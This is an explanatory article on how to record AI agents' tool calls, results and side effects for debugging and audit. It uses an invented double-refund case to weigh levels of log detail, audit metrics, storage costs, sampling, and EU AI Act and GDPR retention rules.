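# Recording AI agents' tool calls, arguments, results and side effects

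## Tool calls, side effects and the logs that record them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until a task ends. A language model by itself only produces text, so it has to call a tool to read a file, query a database, pay out money or send a message. A tool is ordinary software that a developer has connected to the model. A tool call is one request by the model to run a named tool with given values, called arguments, such as a file path, an amount or an e-mail address. The result is whatever the tool returns, including error messages.

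Some tool calls only fetch information. Others have side effects, meaning that they change something outside the agent, such as a file, an account balance or someone's inbox. Side effects are the main reason people other than developers need logs of agent activity, which are records of events that software writes as it runs. Anyone can find a chatbot's wrong answer by reading its text, but if an agent refunds the wrong order, the mistake is in the payment system and the agent's text may show no sign of it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) similarly notes that the main output of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and that its closing message only marks the end of the work.

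### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model that carries out its tool calls and returns the results to it. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools, with the arguments that each one takes.
2. The model produces either a text for the user, which ends the loop, or one or more proposed tool calls. A proposed call is a short piece of structured text with a tool name, arguments and an identifier.
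3. The harness checks the proposal. It may run the call as it stands, refuse it, alter it or hold it until a person decides.
4. The harness runs the call, and the tool acts on some system: the local disk, a company database, a payment service at the other end of a network.
5. The tool returns a result. The harness adds it to the conversation, and the loop starts again from the first step.

*How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes this division of labour as a contract under which "the model never runs anything on its own". The identifier links each call to its result. In an example from Bolin, the model proposes a call to a tool named "shell", with a command that displays a file called README.md. The next entry in the conversation repeats the call's identifier and contains the file's text. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these pairs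 of calls and results.

The call can change at the third step. Anthropic lets developers register hooks, functions that run just before or after a tool call. A hook that runs before the call can allow it, deny it or pass it to a person, and can also replace its arguments. A hook that runs afterwards can replace the tool's output before the model receives it. LangChain makes a widely used framework for building agents, and its *Human-in-the-loop* lists four choices for a human reviewer: approve the call, edit its arguments, reject it, or respond in the tool's place.

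Some tool calls never pass through the developer's harness. For example, Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives the calls and their results only after the work is finished.

### A refund of 40 dollars

Take an invented online shop. A customer writes that one item from a 120-dollar order arrived broken, and asks for the 40 dollars that it cost. The shop's customer-service agent makes four tool calls:

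1. It looks up the order in the shop's database and finds the item, the price and the payment.
2. It asks a payment service, which another company runs, to return 40 dollars to the customer's card.
3. It updates the customer record in the shop's database with a note of the refund.
4. It sends the customer an e-mail that confirms the refund.

The first call changes nothing, and the other three have side effects. The agent then closes the conversation with a message saying it has refunded 40 dollars and sent a confirmation. Two days later the customer writes to say the refund came twice. Since the customer had paid more than 40 dollars, the payment service had no obvious reason to refuse a second 40-dollar refund.

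### Four things that a record may hold

A record of any of these calls may include the call as the model proposed it, the call as the harness executed it, the result, and the change of state in the system the call acted on. For the refund, these are the model's request for 40 dollars, the request the harness sent to the payment service, the service's reply, and the transfer of money.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, give a formal version of most of this. They write a tool call as (*a*, *r*, *S*, *S′*), where *a* is the action that the agent dispatches, *r* is the response it gets back, and *S* and *S′* are the true states of the world before and after. They call a tool atomic if and only if

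*r* ≡ (*S* → *S′*),

that is, if the response faithfully encodes the change. Agent frameworks, they argue, typically assume that all tools are atomic, while real services often are not. Their notation starts from the dispatched action. The checks in the harness make it necessary to add one earlier item, the proposal, since the model may have asked for something else.

Any two of the four can differ. The executed call differs from the proposed call whenever someone edits the arguments. Suppose the model proposes a refund of 60 dollars and a supervisor corrects it to 40. By default, LangChain's software gives the model a notice that the call in its own message is "the one you produced, not the one that executed". If a developer switches this notice off, the conversation contains a call for 60 dollars followed by a success, and a reader can discover the correction only if the tool's output mentions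 the amount. Anthropic's hooks can also change the arguments, with no person involved.

A proposed call can also have a result even if the tool never runs. LangChain's "respond" option skips the tool and returns the reviewer's message as a successful result. LangChain intends it for tools that ask a person a question, and warns developers not to use it to reject calls with side effects. If a supervisor uses it to answer a proposed refund with "leave this one to me", the log will show a proposed refund and a successful result, even though the payment service received no request.

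When the result reported to the model doesn't match what the tool did, the cause is usually a timeout. For example, a payment service may issue a refund, but the network loses its reply. The harness stops waiting and gives the model an error, even though the refund went through. Hooks can cause a less obvious mismatch by changing a tool's output before the model receives it. Anyone reading a "result" in a log therefore needs to know whether it is the output the tool returned or the one the model received.

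A tool call's result differs from the actual change of state often enough that Mansoor and colleagues treat them as separate channels, with a response channel for what the agent receives and an effect channel for what happened on the server. A service may report success after applying only part of a change, so the customer record in the example shows the date of the refund but no amount. It may also apply the whole change but still return old data to anyone who reads the record immediately afterwards.

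Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, distinguishes five outcomes for a request that changes something: the service never executed it, executed it, will execute it late, executed part of it, or executed it more than once. After a timeout, the first three look identical to the agent. If it requested a refund, it may look the refund up, find none and conclude that the request failed, while the original request is still on its way. A success response doesn't prove that the change happened only once, either. In one of the faults that Li simulates, the harness makes one request, but the network delivers it twice and the service acts on both copies. The agent sees an ordinary confirmation, although the change of state doesn't match the single call that the harness executed.

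The number of actions a model proposes can also differ from the number of changes that result. Many network libraries retry a failed request without informing the model, so the model may propose one refund and the customer may get two. Li measured the effect of such hidden retries in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, mail and software deployment. The share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent. Li introduced the faults deliberately, so the figures measure how much harm faults do when they occur, not how often they occur in live systems. The figures also do not cover refunds directly, because repeating a refund in Li's sandbox has no further effect. The shop's partial refund is more like the sandbox's posts and e-mails, where each successful call normally creates a new post or e-mail.

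### Transcript, trace and audit log

Three kinds of record commonly go by the name of "the log", and they differ in what they are for and who reads them.

A chat transcript contains the messages between the user and the agent. The customer reads it, and so may a customer service colleague who takes over the conversation. The harness keeps a longer version so that the model can carry on with the task. This version seems more useful as evidence because it includes the tool calls and their results, but it may not stay complete. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step Bolin calls compaction. The exact arguments of an early call can be lost this way unless the harness saves the earlier items elsewhere.

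A debugging trace helps developers find out why a run failed, was slow or was expensive. It usually consists of spans, which are timed entries for single operations, nested to show which operation started which. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and compared what each approach captures. They put timing, token counts (a measure of how much text the model processed) and cost in one category, and the inputs and results of operations in another. They do not count an approach as recording inputs and results if it stores only identifiers, timestamps and a status. A trace with only those fields could show that the refund tool ran for 1.8 seconds and finished normally, but not how much it refunded.

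An audit log is for people who were not present and may not trust those who were, such as investigators, regulators or the other side in a dispute. According to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), these readers ask what happened, whether it complied with the rules, and who or what was responsible. The paper describes an agent that sends an e-mail after reading customer records. The log contains both actions, but it omits that the agent first tried to send a different e-mail, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved the second version. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell a compliant run from one that circumvented the policy. An audit log therefore has to include refusals, retries and approvals, which a developer investigating a slow response might ignore. It also has to be hard to alter without detection.

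More entries do not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that detailed logs may still fail to provide sufficient evidence, and Nian and colleagues give a simple reason. Suppose that the shop requires a person's approval before every refund. If no entry has a field for approvals, nobody can determine from the log whether a given refund broke the rule, however many thousands of events it contains. (How much detail is enough is a matter of its own.)

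The kinds of log differ in purpose and fields, but one database can hold several of them. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, the documentation for an agent that looks after cloud systems, describes a single store that receives nine types of event. One type holds the agent's chat responses and another the model's token use. A third marks the start and end of each tool call, with its input, its output and an identifier that pairs the two, and a fourth holds a person's approvals and rejections. A shared trace identifier lets a reader follow one request across all the event types. The listed fields for a tool call don't show whether the affected system changed as the output indicates, so a reader would have to check that elsewhere.

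### "The refund came twice"

If the shop's investigator had only the chat transcript, they would see the customer's request, the agent's closing message about a 40-dollar refund, and the complaint two days later. The closing message would probably read the same whether the money moved once or twice. In Li's experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs that produced a duplicate.

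The confirmation e-mail and the note in the customer record add less than they seem to. The agent wrote both of them on the strength of the result that it had received from the refund tool, so if that result hid a second refund, both will mention one. Several quite different histories fit the same transcript:

| What happened | Refund calls the model proposed | Requests the harness sent | Results the model received | Refunds made |
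|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first reply got lost, and the model tried again | 2 | 2 | timeout, then success | 2 |
| A network library repeated the request by itself | 1 | 2 | success | 2 |
| A supervisor's approval went in twice, and the tool ran each time | 1 | 2 | success | 2 |
| The network delivered one request twice | 1 | 1 | success | 2 |
| An employee had also refunded the customer by hand | 1 | 1 | success | 2 |
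| The customer mistook a pending and a final bank entry for two refunds | 1 | 1 | success | 1 |

LangChain warns that a doubled approval can happen when a reviewer submits several answers together and one of them is invalid. The tools for the other answers can run while their requests still appear as pending, and if the reviewer answers those requests again, the tools run twice.

The investigator could use the proposed calls to separate the first history from the rest. The number of requests sent would rule out more histories, although a log may miss the library's repeat, depending on where in the system the developer placed the recording. The library's repeat and the doubled approval have the same counts, so the investigator would also need a record of the approvals to tell them apart. The agent's own entries could be complete and correct and still be identical for the duplicate delivery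 and the refund by hand. To distinguish those two, the investigator would need the payment service's records of who requested each refund.

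## Deciding how much detail to record

The agent's own log could help the shop's investigator rule out some explanations for the double refund, but only if it contained the right fields. The developer has to choose those fields before anything goes wrong. Each one takes up storage, and many contain customer data.

### Four levels of detail

The smallest useful entry contains only metadata: the tool's name, the time, the duration, whether the call succeeded, and an identifier for the run it belonged to. The identifier matters because unlinked calls don't show how a task unfolded. Wang and colleagues count a log as covering an execution only if it links several events to the same run.

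The next level adds hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. The harness stores a hash of the arguments and another of the result, then discards the content. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, suggests this for deployments that handle private data. A reader can use a hash to check a document they already have. If the customer forwards a confirmation e-mail, for example, the shop can hash its text and see whether it matches exactly what the agent sent. But the shop can't recover a lost e-mail from its hash.

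Hashing also hides short values poorly, because anyone can hash every possible value and look for a match. A refund on a 120-dollar order, for example, has only about 12,000 possible values in cents. A keyed hash prevents this because computing it also requires a secret key. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) suggests keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, and an encrypted or access-controlled store for text that a reviewer needs to read.

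At the third level, the log holds the content itself, redacted by software that removes or replaces sensitive values. A reader can see the 40 dollars and the order number but not the customer's address. The AWS guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends redacting personal data before it reaches the log. If the harness keeps no other copy, nobody can undo a redaction that removed too much.

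The fullest level keeps all the content, plus the state of the affected system before and after the call. For the refund, that state could be the total refunded on the order, read from the payment service each time. A total of 0 before and 80 after would reveal a duplicate even if the agent had made only one request. The record would not show a second refund that went through after the final reading.

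| Question | Metadata only | Metadata with hashes | Redacted content | Full content and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the refund tool run, and when? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Did two refund calls have identical arguments? | no | yes | only if redaction kept the differences | yes |
| How much did the agent ask to refund? | no | only by guessing | yes | yes |
| Where did the confirmation go? | no | only by testing a known address | no, if the address was removed | yes |
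| How much had the shop refunded before and after? | no | no | no | yes |

### Five conditions for an audit

To judge whether a log has enough detail, Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an auditor has to reach. They write it as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*),

where *s* is the action, *c* the context in which it happened, *ν* the finding that it complied with a rule or violated it, *r* whoever or whatever was responsible, and *σ* the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. Each part of the verdict depends on one property of the system, which they call a dimension, and they propose two measures for each.

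| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of required fields that a reader can recover for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the log shows; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the log can settle; delay between a violation and the moment the log reveals it |
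| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain from the tool back to the person who gave the task; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can the record be trusted? | Protection on a scale of none, append-only, hash-chained and signed; time needed to verify it |

The measures come in pairs because a serious gap may not show up in one number. For example, a log that shows nine out of ten phases could be missing one step or a thousand.

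Nian and colleagues formally define a run as auditable if seven of their ten measures meet thresholds that the operator sets. The definition excludes the other three (detection delay, chain length and verification time), which describe how good or how laborious the audit is. The paper has no guidance on setting the thresholds, so two operators could reach opposite conclusions about the same log. It also has no proof that the five dimensions are sufficient. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how to collect evidence, not as a sixth dimension.

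### Coverage and fidelity of the refund log

The measures for the first dimension, action coverage and record fidelity, bear most directly on the level of detail. Let *S* be the relevant actions in a run, *F*(*s*) the fields needed to reconstruct the effect of action *s*, and *R*(*s*) the fields about *s* that a reader can recover from the log. Then

action coverage = |{*s* ∈ *S* : *R*(*s*) ≠ ∅}| / |*S*|

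and record fidelity is the average of

|*F*(*s*) ∩ *R*(*s*)| / |*F*(*s*)|

over the actions that have at least one recoverable field.

Suppose the shop decides it needs six fields for each call: tool name, time, status, arguments, result, and change of state. Its log has entries for all four calls in the refund run, but each entry contains only the first three fields. Action coverage is 4/4 = 1, and record fidelity is 3/6 = 0.5.

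If the log contained all six fields for three of the calls but only three fields for the refund, fidelity would rise to 0.875, although the missing fields would be the ones the investigator wants. Deleting the refund entry would raise fidelity to 1 and lower coverage to 0.75. An operator should therefore report fidelity and coverage together, and separately for each tool.

Measuring coverage also requires a count of what actually happened, which has to come from outside the log. If a network library sent the refund request twice but the log shows it once, the log would look normal even though coverage is only four out of five requests, or 0.8.

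### A rule that the log cannot settle

Suppose the shop has a rule that refunds above 100 dollars need a person's approval. Checking it requires two fields, the amount and the approval. Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes for such a check: the run complied, it violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. They prove (Proposition 1) that if a field the rule needs is missing from every entry that could supply it, the outcome is always the third, because deciding the rule requires recovering all of its required fields.

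If the log records approvals but not amounts, a refund without an approval could be for 40 dollars, which is allowed, or 110 dollars, which isn't. The proposition is slightly stricter than common sense, since a refund with a recorded approval complies whatever its amount. But an auditor would ask about the refunds without approval.

AWS's recommended standard log entry has seven fields: a timestamp, identifiers for the trace, agent and session, the type of operation, the reason for the decision, and the outcome. A shop that recorded only these would have no separate field for the refund amount or the approval. It is safer to list the fields each rule needs and compare that list with the log's format before the agent goes live. The harness can also store whether a refund was above or below 100 dollars instead of the amount itself. That would be enough to check this rule, but if the shop later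 lowered the limit to 50 dollars, the log would not show which of the refunds below 100 dollars exceeded it.

Missing fields have already caused problems in research on agent monitoring. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never timestamps, and general-purpose rules flagged 29.3 percent of the harmless runs.

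Shah and Kathrotia built a logging layer for a harness and put faults into 120 of 240 test runs. One type of fault reused an old approval, and another dropped a user's instruction when the harness shortened the conversation. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7 percent of the violations. Their full format, which also records approvals, the sources of information and what the harness dropped, revealed 98.3 percent. They chose faults of the kind the format was designed to catch, so the difference mostly shows the effect of leaving out a needed field, not how often such faults occur in practice. Many of the missing facts lay outside the tool calls, so recording those calls in more detail would have revealed few more violations.

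### The evidence behind the framework

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three bodies of evidence, all from tools that they built themselves.

The first is a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner checks program code for known weaknesses without running it. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. Of all 617 findings, 64 percent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues reason that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, and they call the result a lower bound on the problem.

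That is hard to accept for unconfirmed findings. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, tested the scanner on their own benchmark of 42 known vulnerabilities, where it found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. But when a later version scanned the assistant OpenClaw, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a competing tool, reports that a manual check of the scanner's findings confirmed no vulnerabilities in Langflow and three in Aider. None of these results shows how many of the 617 are real, and even a real security flaw is only indirect evidence about a log.

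The second body of evidence concerns speed. Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against rules, and saves a signed record. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so it is hard to argue that recording is too slow. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. These tests provide little evidence about whether an auditor could reconstruct a real incident from the records, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not done a complete audit on any deployed system.

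Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) address missing logs in *When Only the Final Text Survives*. They give each agent in a group a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words, so an auditor who holds the keys can estimate which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 percent of the text correctly. They also removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and asked a model which agent had caused the failure. When the text carried the hidden word-choice marks, the model was right in 21.5 to 24.5 percent of cases, depending on the procedure, compared with at most 4.2 percent without them. When the marked transcripts kept the agents' names, it was right in 33 to 54 percent.

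The marks have to be in place before the agent writes the text, and they only cover text. In the refund case, they might show which agent wrote the closing message, but they couldn't recover the amount or show whether the money moved twice.

### What the detail costs

As an illustration, a million calls a day would take up 0.5 GB at 500 bytes each, or 20 GB at 20 KB each. The 500-byte figure is close to the 524-byte average that Shah and Kathrotia measured for records made mostly of identifiers, labels and hashes; they measured 711 bytes for an action. Screenshots would take far more space. A typical run in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis, produced tens to a few hundred recorded steps, with 64 in one example. At 64 steps a run, a million entries represent about 15,600 runs.

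Storage time matters as much as size. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. Seven years of 20 KB entries would fill about 51 TB. If the shop kept 500-byte entries for seven years and the full content for only 14 days, it would need about 1.6 TB. (Some of these periods are not the operator's to choose, because laws set minimums.)

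### Recording everything or recording little

The argument for recording everything is that nobody can predict what questions will come up later. The customer complained two days after the refund, and by then any field that nobody had saved was gone. People affected by an agent's actions also need evidence to challenge those actions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, say that every consequential action should be traceable to a person and open to challenge afterwards.

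One reason to record little is that tool calls can contain personal data. *ToolMinimize* (2026) sorts such data in their arguments into ten categories, including health, finances, location, family ties and daily habits. A complete log gathers this data in one place, often keeps it longer than the original systems would, and so attracts thieves and curious employees. The shop may protect its customer database carefully and then copy the same addresses into a log that every developer can search.

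Supporters of full recording can reply that these are problems of access and storage. Nian and colleagues list redaction, encryption, hashed summaries and selective recording as ways to reduce them, but say they haven't shown which of these keep a record good enough for an audit. Opponents of full recording can reply that most questions are more predictable than they seem. The shop knows its approval rule in advance, so it can save the two fields the rule needs instead of the whole conversation. It can also stop sending unnecessary data. ToolMinimize rewrites the arguments before the tool runs, so both the tool and the log receive less data.

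Protecting privacy can require a more detailed log, however. An auditor has to know what the tools returned to find out whether an agent read personal data it had no reason to read. The test environment in *PrivacyPeek* (2026), which checks for this, saves the name, arguments and return value of every call. With metadata alone, the shop could tell that the agent had opened a customer's file but not whether the file included a medical note.

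A reasonable compromise is to split the record. The main log has a short entry for every call, with the fields that the rules need and a hash of the rest. The full content goes into a separate encrypted store, with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date. After the content is deleted, the shop can still check any surviving copy against the hash. It can no longer answer new questions about the content, so the deletion date should allow for the time complaints usually take to arrive.

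### More detail for riskier calls

The shop doesn't need the same detail for every call. It can record more detail about calls that change something, and the most about calls it can't undo.

| Call in the refund run | Detail worth keeping |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | Metadata, the order number, and a hash of the record that came back |
| Refund 40 dollars | Full arguments and result, any approval, and the total refunded before and after |
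| Add a note to the customer record | The old and new text of the fields that changed |
| Send the confirmation | The full text and address in the encrypted store, with a hash in the main log |

Suppose that 900,000 of the million daily calls in this example only read data and their records take 500 bytes each, while records of the other 100,000 take 20 KB each. The total is 2.45 GB a day, about an eighth of the storage needed to record every call in full detail.

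Reading data can also have serious consequences, as the medical note shows, so the level of detail should depend on the data's sensitivity as well as the type of call. Even though the lookup changes nothing, it could cause the agent to refund the wrong item if the database returned the wrong order. The shop could use the hash to discover this only if it could still retrieve the order as it stood at the time.

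### Why a random sample is not enough

Companies that run large online services often save only some of their traces, which is called sampling. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) distinguishes head-based sampling, which ignores how useful an individual trace might be, from tail-based sampling, in which the software waits until a request ends to decide whether to save its trace and can take the whole trace into account.

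A random sample works well for monitoring performance. If 2 percent of a million calls fail and the shop saves 10,000 calls at random, its estimate of the failure rate will usually be within 0.3 percentage points of the truth. But a dispute is about one particular call, and a log that keeps 1 percent of calls has a 99 percent chance of missing it. If the software selects each call independently, it will save both calls in a double refund only once in 10,000 cases.

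Sampling is most likely to miss rare events. *Gleaner* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in online services, criticises random head-based sampling because it mostly keeps common, healthy traces and is likely to lose unusual ones. At a sampling rate of 1 percent, a fault that occurs 20 times a day would go unrecorded on about four days out of five.

Tail-based sampling is better at catching errors and slow requests, but the double refund might not appear as either. If the network delivered one request twice, every call in the run succeeded at normal speed. The first sign of trouble was the customer's message two days later, long after the software had kept or discarded the run's record.

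Sampling also makes missing entries harder to interpret. A refund without an approval entry suggests that nobody approved it if the log is complete, but in a sampled log the software may have discarded the approval. The shop can still review a random selection of entries, for instance by having a supervisor check 200 random refunds a week. It can also save the full content of only a random share of harmless lookups, as long as every call that changes something has its own entry.

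## What laws and standards ask for

So far, the shop has chosen its log fields and deletion dates to suit its own investigations. European Union law restricts some of those choices. The AI Act will require logs from certain AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits what companies may keep about people. Neither law has a rule specifically for tool calls. Some expert guidance does, but companies don't have to follow it.

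### Which agents the AI Act covers

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, whose safety an outside body has to assess (Annex I), or if its intended use is on a list that includes recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III). A shop's agent that answers customers and refunds 40 dollars probably isn't high-risk, so the Act probably doesn't require the shop to log its calls.

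Suppose the shop also uses an agent to screen job applications. The agent opens each application, saves a score in the recruitment database, changes the applicant's status and sends rejection e-mails. This agent is very likely high-risk, in which case three articles are relevant.

Under Article 12, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep those logs, and Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep them. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A shop that built and used its own screening agent would be both.

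None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. For Annex III systems, such as the screening agent, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For Annex I systems, they start on 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

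Older systems may be exempt for longer. If the shop's supplier first sold the screening agent before December 2027, the Act will apply only once the design changes significantly. A recital in the Omnibus extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. It leaves unclear whether replacing the language model inside an agent is a significant change, which matters because suppliers often do that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

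For Annex I products, the Commission can also limit Articles 12 and 19 where product-safety law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

### What counts as an event

Article 12 requires that a system can record events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and letting the deployer monitor its operation. The article doesn't define an event, and for most systems it doesn't list the fields to record.

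Remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd, is the exception. Article 12(3) requires these logs to include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't specifically require a record of what happens afterwards, so if an agent used a match to block someone's entry pass, the log would have to include the face image that matched, but Article 12(3) wouldn't specifically require it to show that the pass was blocked.

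The Act's definitions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Article 12* gives alongside the text, help a little with other systems. Input data are data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output, and outputs include decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. The text that comes back when the screening agent opens an application therefore fits the definition of input data, and the arguments the agent sends to the e-mail tool look like an output. The changed status in the recruitment database is the influence on the environment that the definition mentions, rather than input data or an output, and the general part of Article 12 doesn't say whether a log has to show it.

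On a narrow reading, a log could satisfy Article 12 with little more than times, tool names and outcomes. Supporters of this reading can argue that the legislators chose to require input data only for biometric systems. On a broader reading, the article's three purposes determine which fields a log needs. An entry showing only that the e-mail tool ran at 14:02 and succeeded doesn't help anyone find out whether the agent is unfairly rejecting older applicants. That requires knowing whom the agent rejected, what it had read about them and what score it saved.

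The broader reading is more convincing because Article 12 ties the recording of events to what they are needed for. Even so, that reading doesn't fix which fields to record. A hash of the application might be enough if the shop reliably keeps the original elsewhere, and recording the database's state before and after each change might be unnecessary if the database keeps its own history. No authority has enforced either reading, since the duty doesn't apply yet. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, and these would be the natural place to settle the question.

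The appliedAI Institute's engineering guidance, *Record-Keeping*, recommends an inference log, which records each model run and related information. This can help identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. For an agent, though, the log would contain the call as the model proposed it and could miss a change that the harness or a supervisor made before the call ran.

The Omnibus mentions agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The codes describe which technologies a body is competent to assess and don't affect what a log must contain.

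### How long to keep the log

Article 26(6), as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, "unless provided otherwise in applicable Union or national law", in particular data protection law. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

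Under Article 26(6), another law could make the six-month period shorter as well as longer, but summaries of the rule tend to omit this exception. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary mentions only the six months. Baig and Kazmi's *Article 19* paraphrases the provider's duty as six months or longer, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations* uses similar wording for deployers.

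This affects the split record described earlier, in which the shop keeps short entries for years but deletes the full content after 14 days. That may be fine for the refund agent, but the screening agent's content store is probably part of its automatically generated log, so deleting it after two weeks would breach Article 26(6) unless another law required the deletion. The shop could avoid some of this problem by deciding beforehand which content the log needs, because the article requires it to keep the logs the system generates but doesn't itself prescribe their contents.

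The duty also covers only logs under the deployer's control. If the agent's supplier runs a tool on its own servers and never passes on the details, the shop can't keep them, though a contract can require the supplier to hand them over. The duty doesn't cover records generated by other systems either. A mail company's delivery records may be the best evidence that a rejection reached the applicant, but the screening agent didn't generate them, so Article 26(6) doesn't require the mail company to keep them for six months.

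A deletion schedule isn't enough either. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't show that these cover the relevant AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The shop could test this in an afternoon by asking a colleague to find every tool call from one application five months ago.

### What data protection law allows

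The GDPR still applies alongside the AI Act. The Omnibus restates that EU data protection law covers personal data that companies process in connection with their duties under the Act. Personal data means any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A log entry without a name can still qualify, because the company can match an order number or applicant number to a person in its own database.

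Three of the GDPR's rules pull against a complete log:

- **Minimisation.** A company may process only the personal data that it needs for a stated purpose. "We might want it one day" is a poor justification for saving every result in full.
- **Storage limitation.** A company may keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no number of months, so the shop has to choose a period and be able to defend it.
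- **Erasure.** People can ask a company to delete their data in certain circumstances, for example when the company no longer needs them. There are exceptions, including for data that the company needs to comply with a legal obligation or to handle legal claims.

A rejected applicant might ask the shop to erase their data after three months. Once Article 26(6) applies, the shop can answer that the law obliges it to keep the log for six months. But Article 26(6) makes an exception where data protection law provides otherwise, so each law refers to the other. It seems sensible to decide field by field what to erase. Anyone who later has to check for discrimination would find it hard to do without the applicant's number, the score and the status change. They probably wouldn't need the home address, which the shop should have kept out of the log.

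The AI Act sets no minimum retention period for the refund agent's log, so the shop has to rely on its own reasons for keeping each field, such as answering complaints and defending itself in disputes. Those are good reasons to keep the amount, the order number and the payment service's reply until customers can no longer bring a claim, but weaker reasons to keep the full text of every e-mail for seven years. If tax law requires the shop to keep proof of a refund for longer, its accounts will usually provide that without the agent's log.

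The GDPR can also favour a more detailed entry, because a company has to be able to demonstrate that it complies.

### Whether a hash is still personal data

Hashing an e-mail address doesn't take it outside the GDPR, at least while the shop holds the log, because the shop can still match the hash against its customer list. Data that can be linked back to a person using additional information are pseudonymised, and the GDPR still treats them as personal data. Its rules on purpose, storage and erasure therefore apply to the hash too.

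A keyed hash keeps outsiders from doing the same, but the shop still can because it has the key. If the shop destroyed every copy of the key, nobody could match the hash to an address any more. The entry might still identify the customer through the order number or the exact time and amount of the refund.

Whether logged data are personal data can depend on who holds them. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient has a means of identifying the person that they could reasonably be expected to use. An outside auditor who gets keyed hashes, without the key or the customer list, may therefore hold no personal data. With ordinary hashes, the auditor could hash any address they already knew and look for a match in the log.

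An erasure request is hard to carry out if the log is built so that nobody can remove an entry. The split record reduces the problem, but a hash left behind in the main log may itself need to go. (Methods for detecting alterations, and how they cope with deletion, come later.)

### Unfinished standards

Standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. The main candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached its final draft and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, gives a publication date of 14 June 2027. That would leave less than six months before the duties begin for Annex III systems.

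The 2025 draft was meant to provide common capabilities, requirements and "a supporting information model" for logging events. An information model defines what information a record contains and how the pieces relate, so it could specify whether records should include a tool call's arguments and results. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's summary of the 2026 version, mentions capabilities and requirements but no information model. The summary may have left it out only to be shorter, but the finished standard may not contain a list of fields for tool calls.

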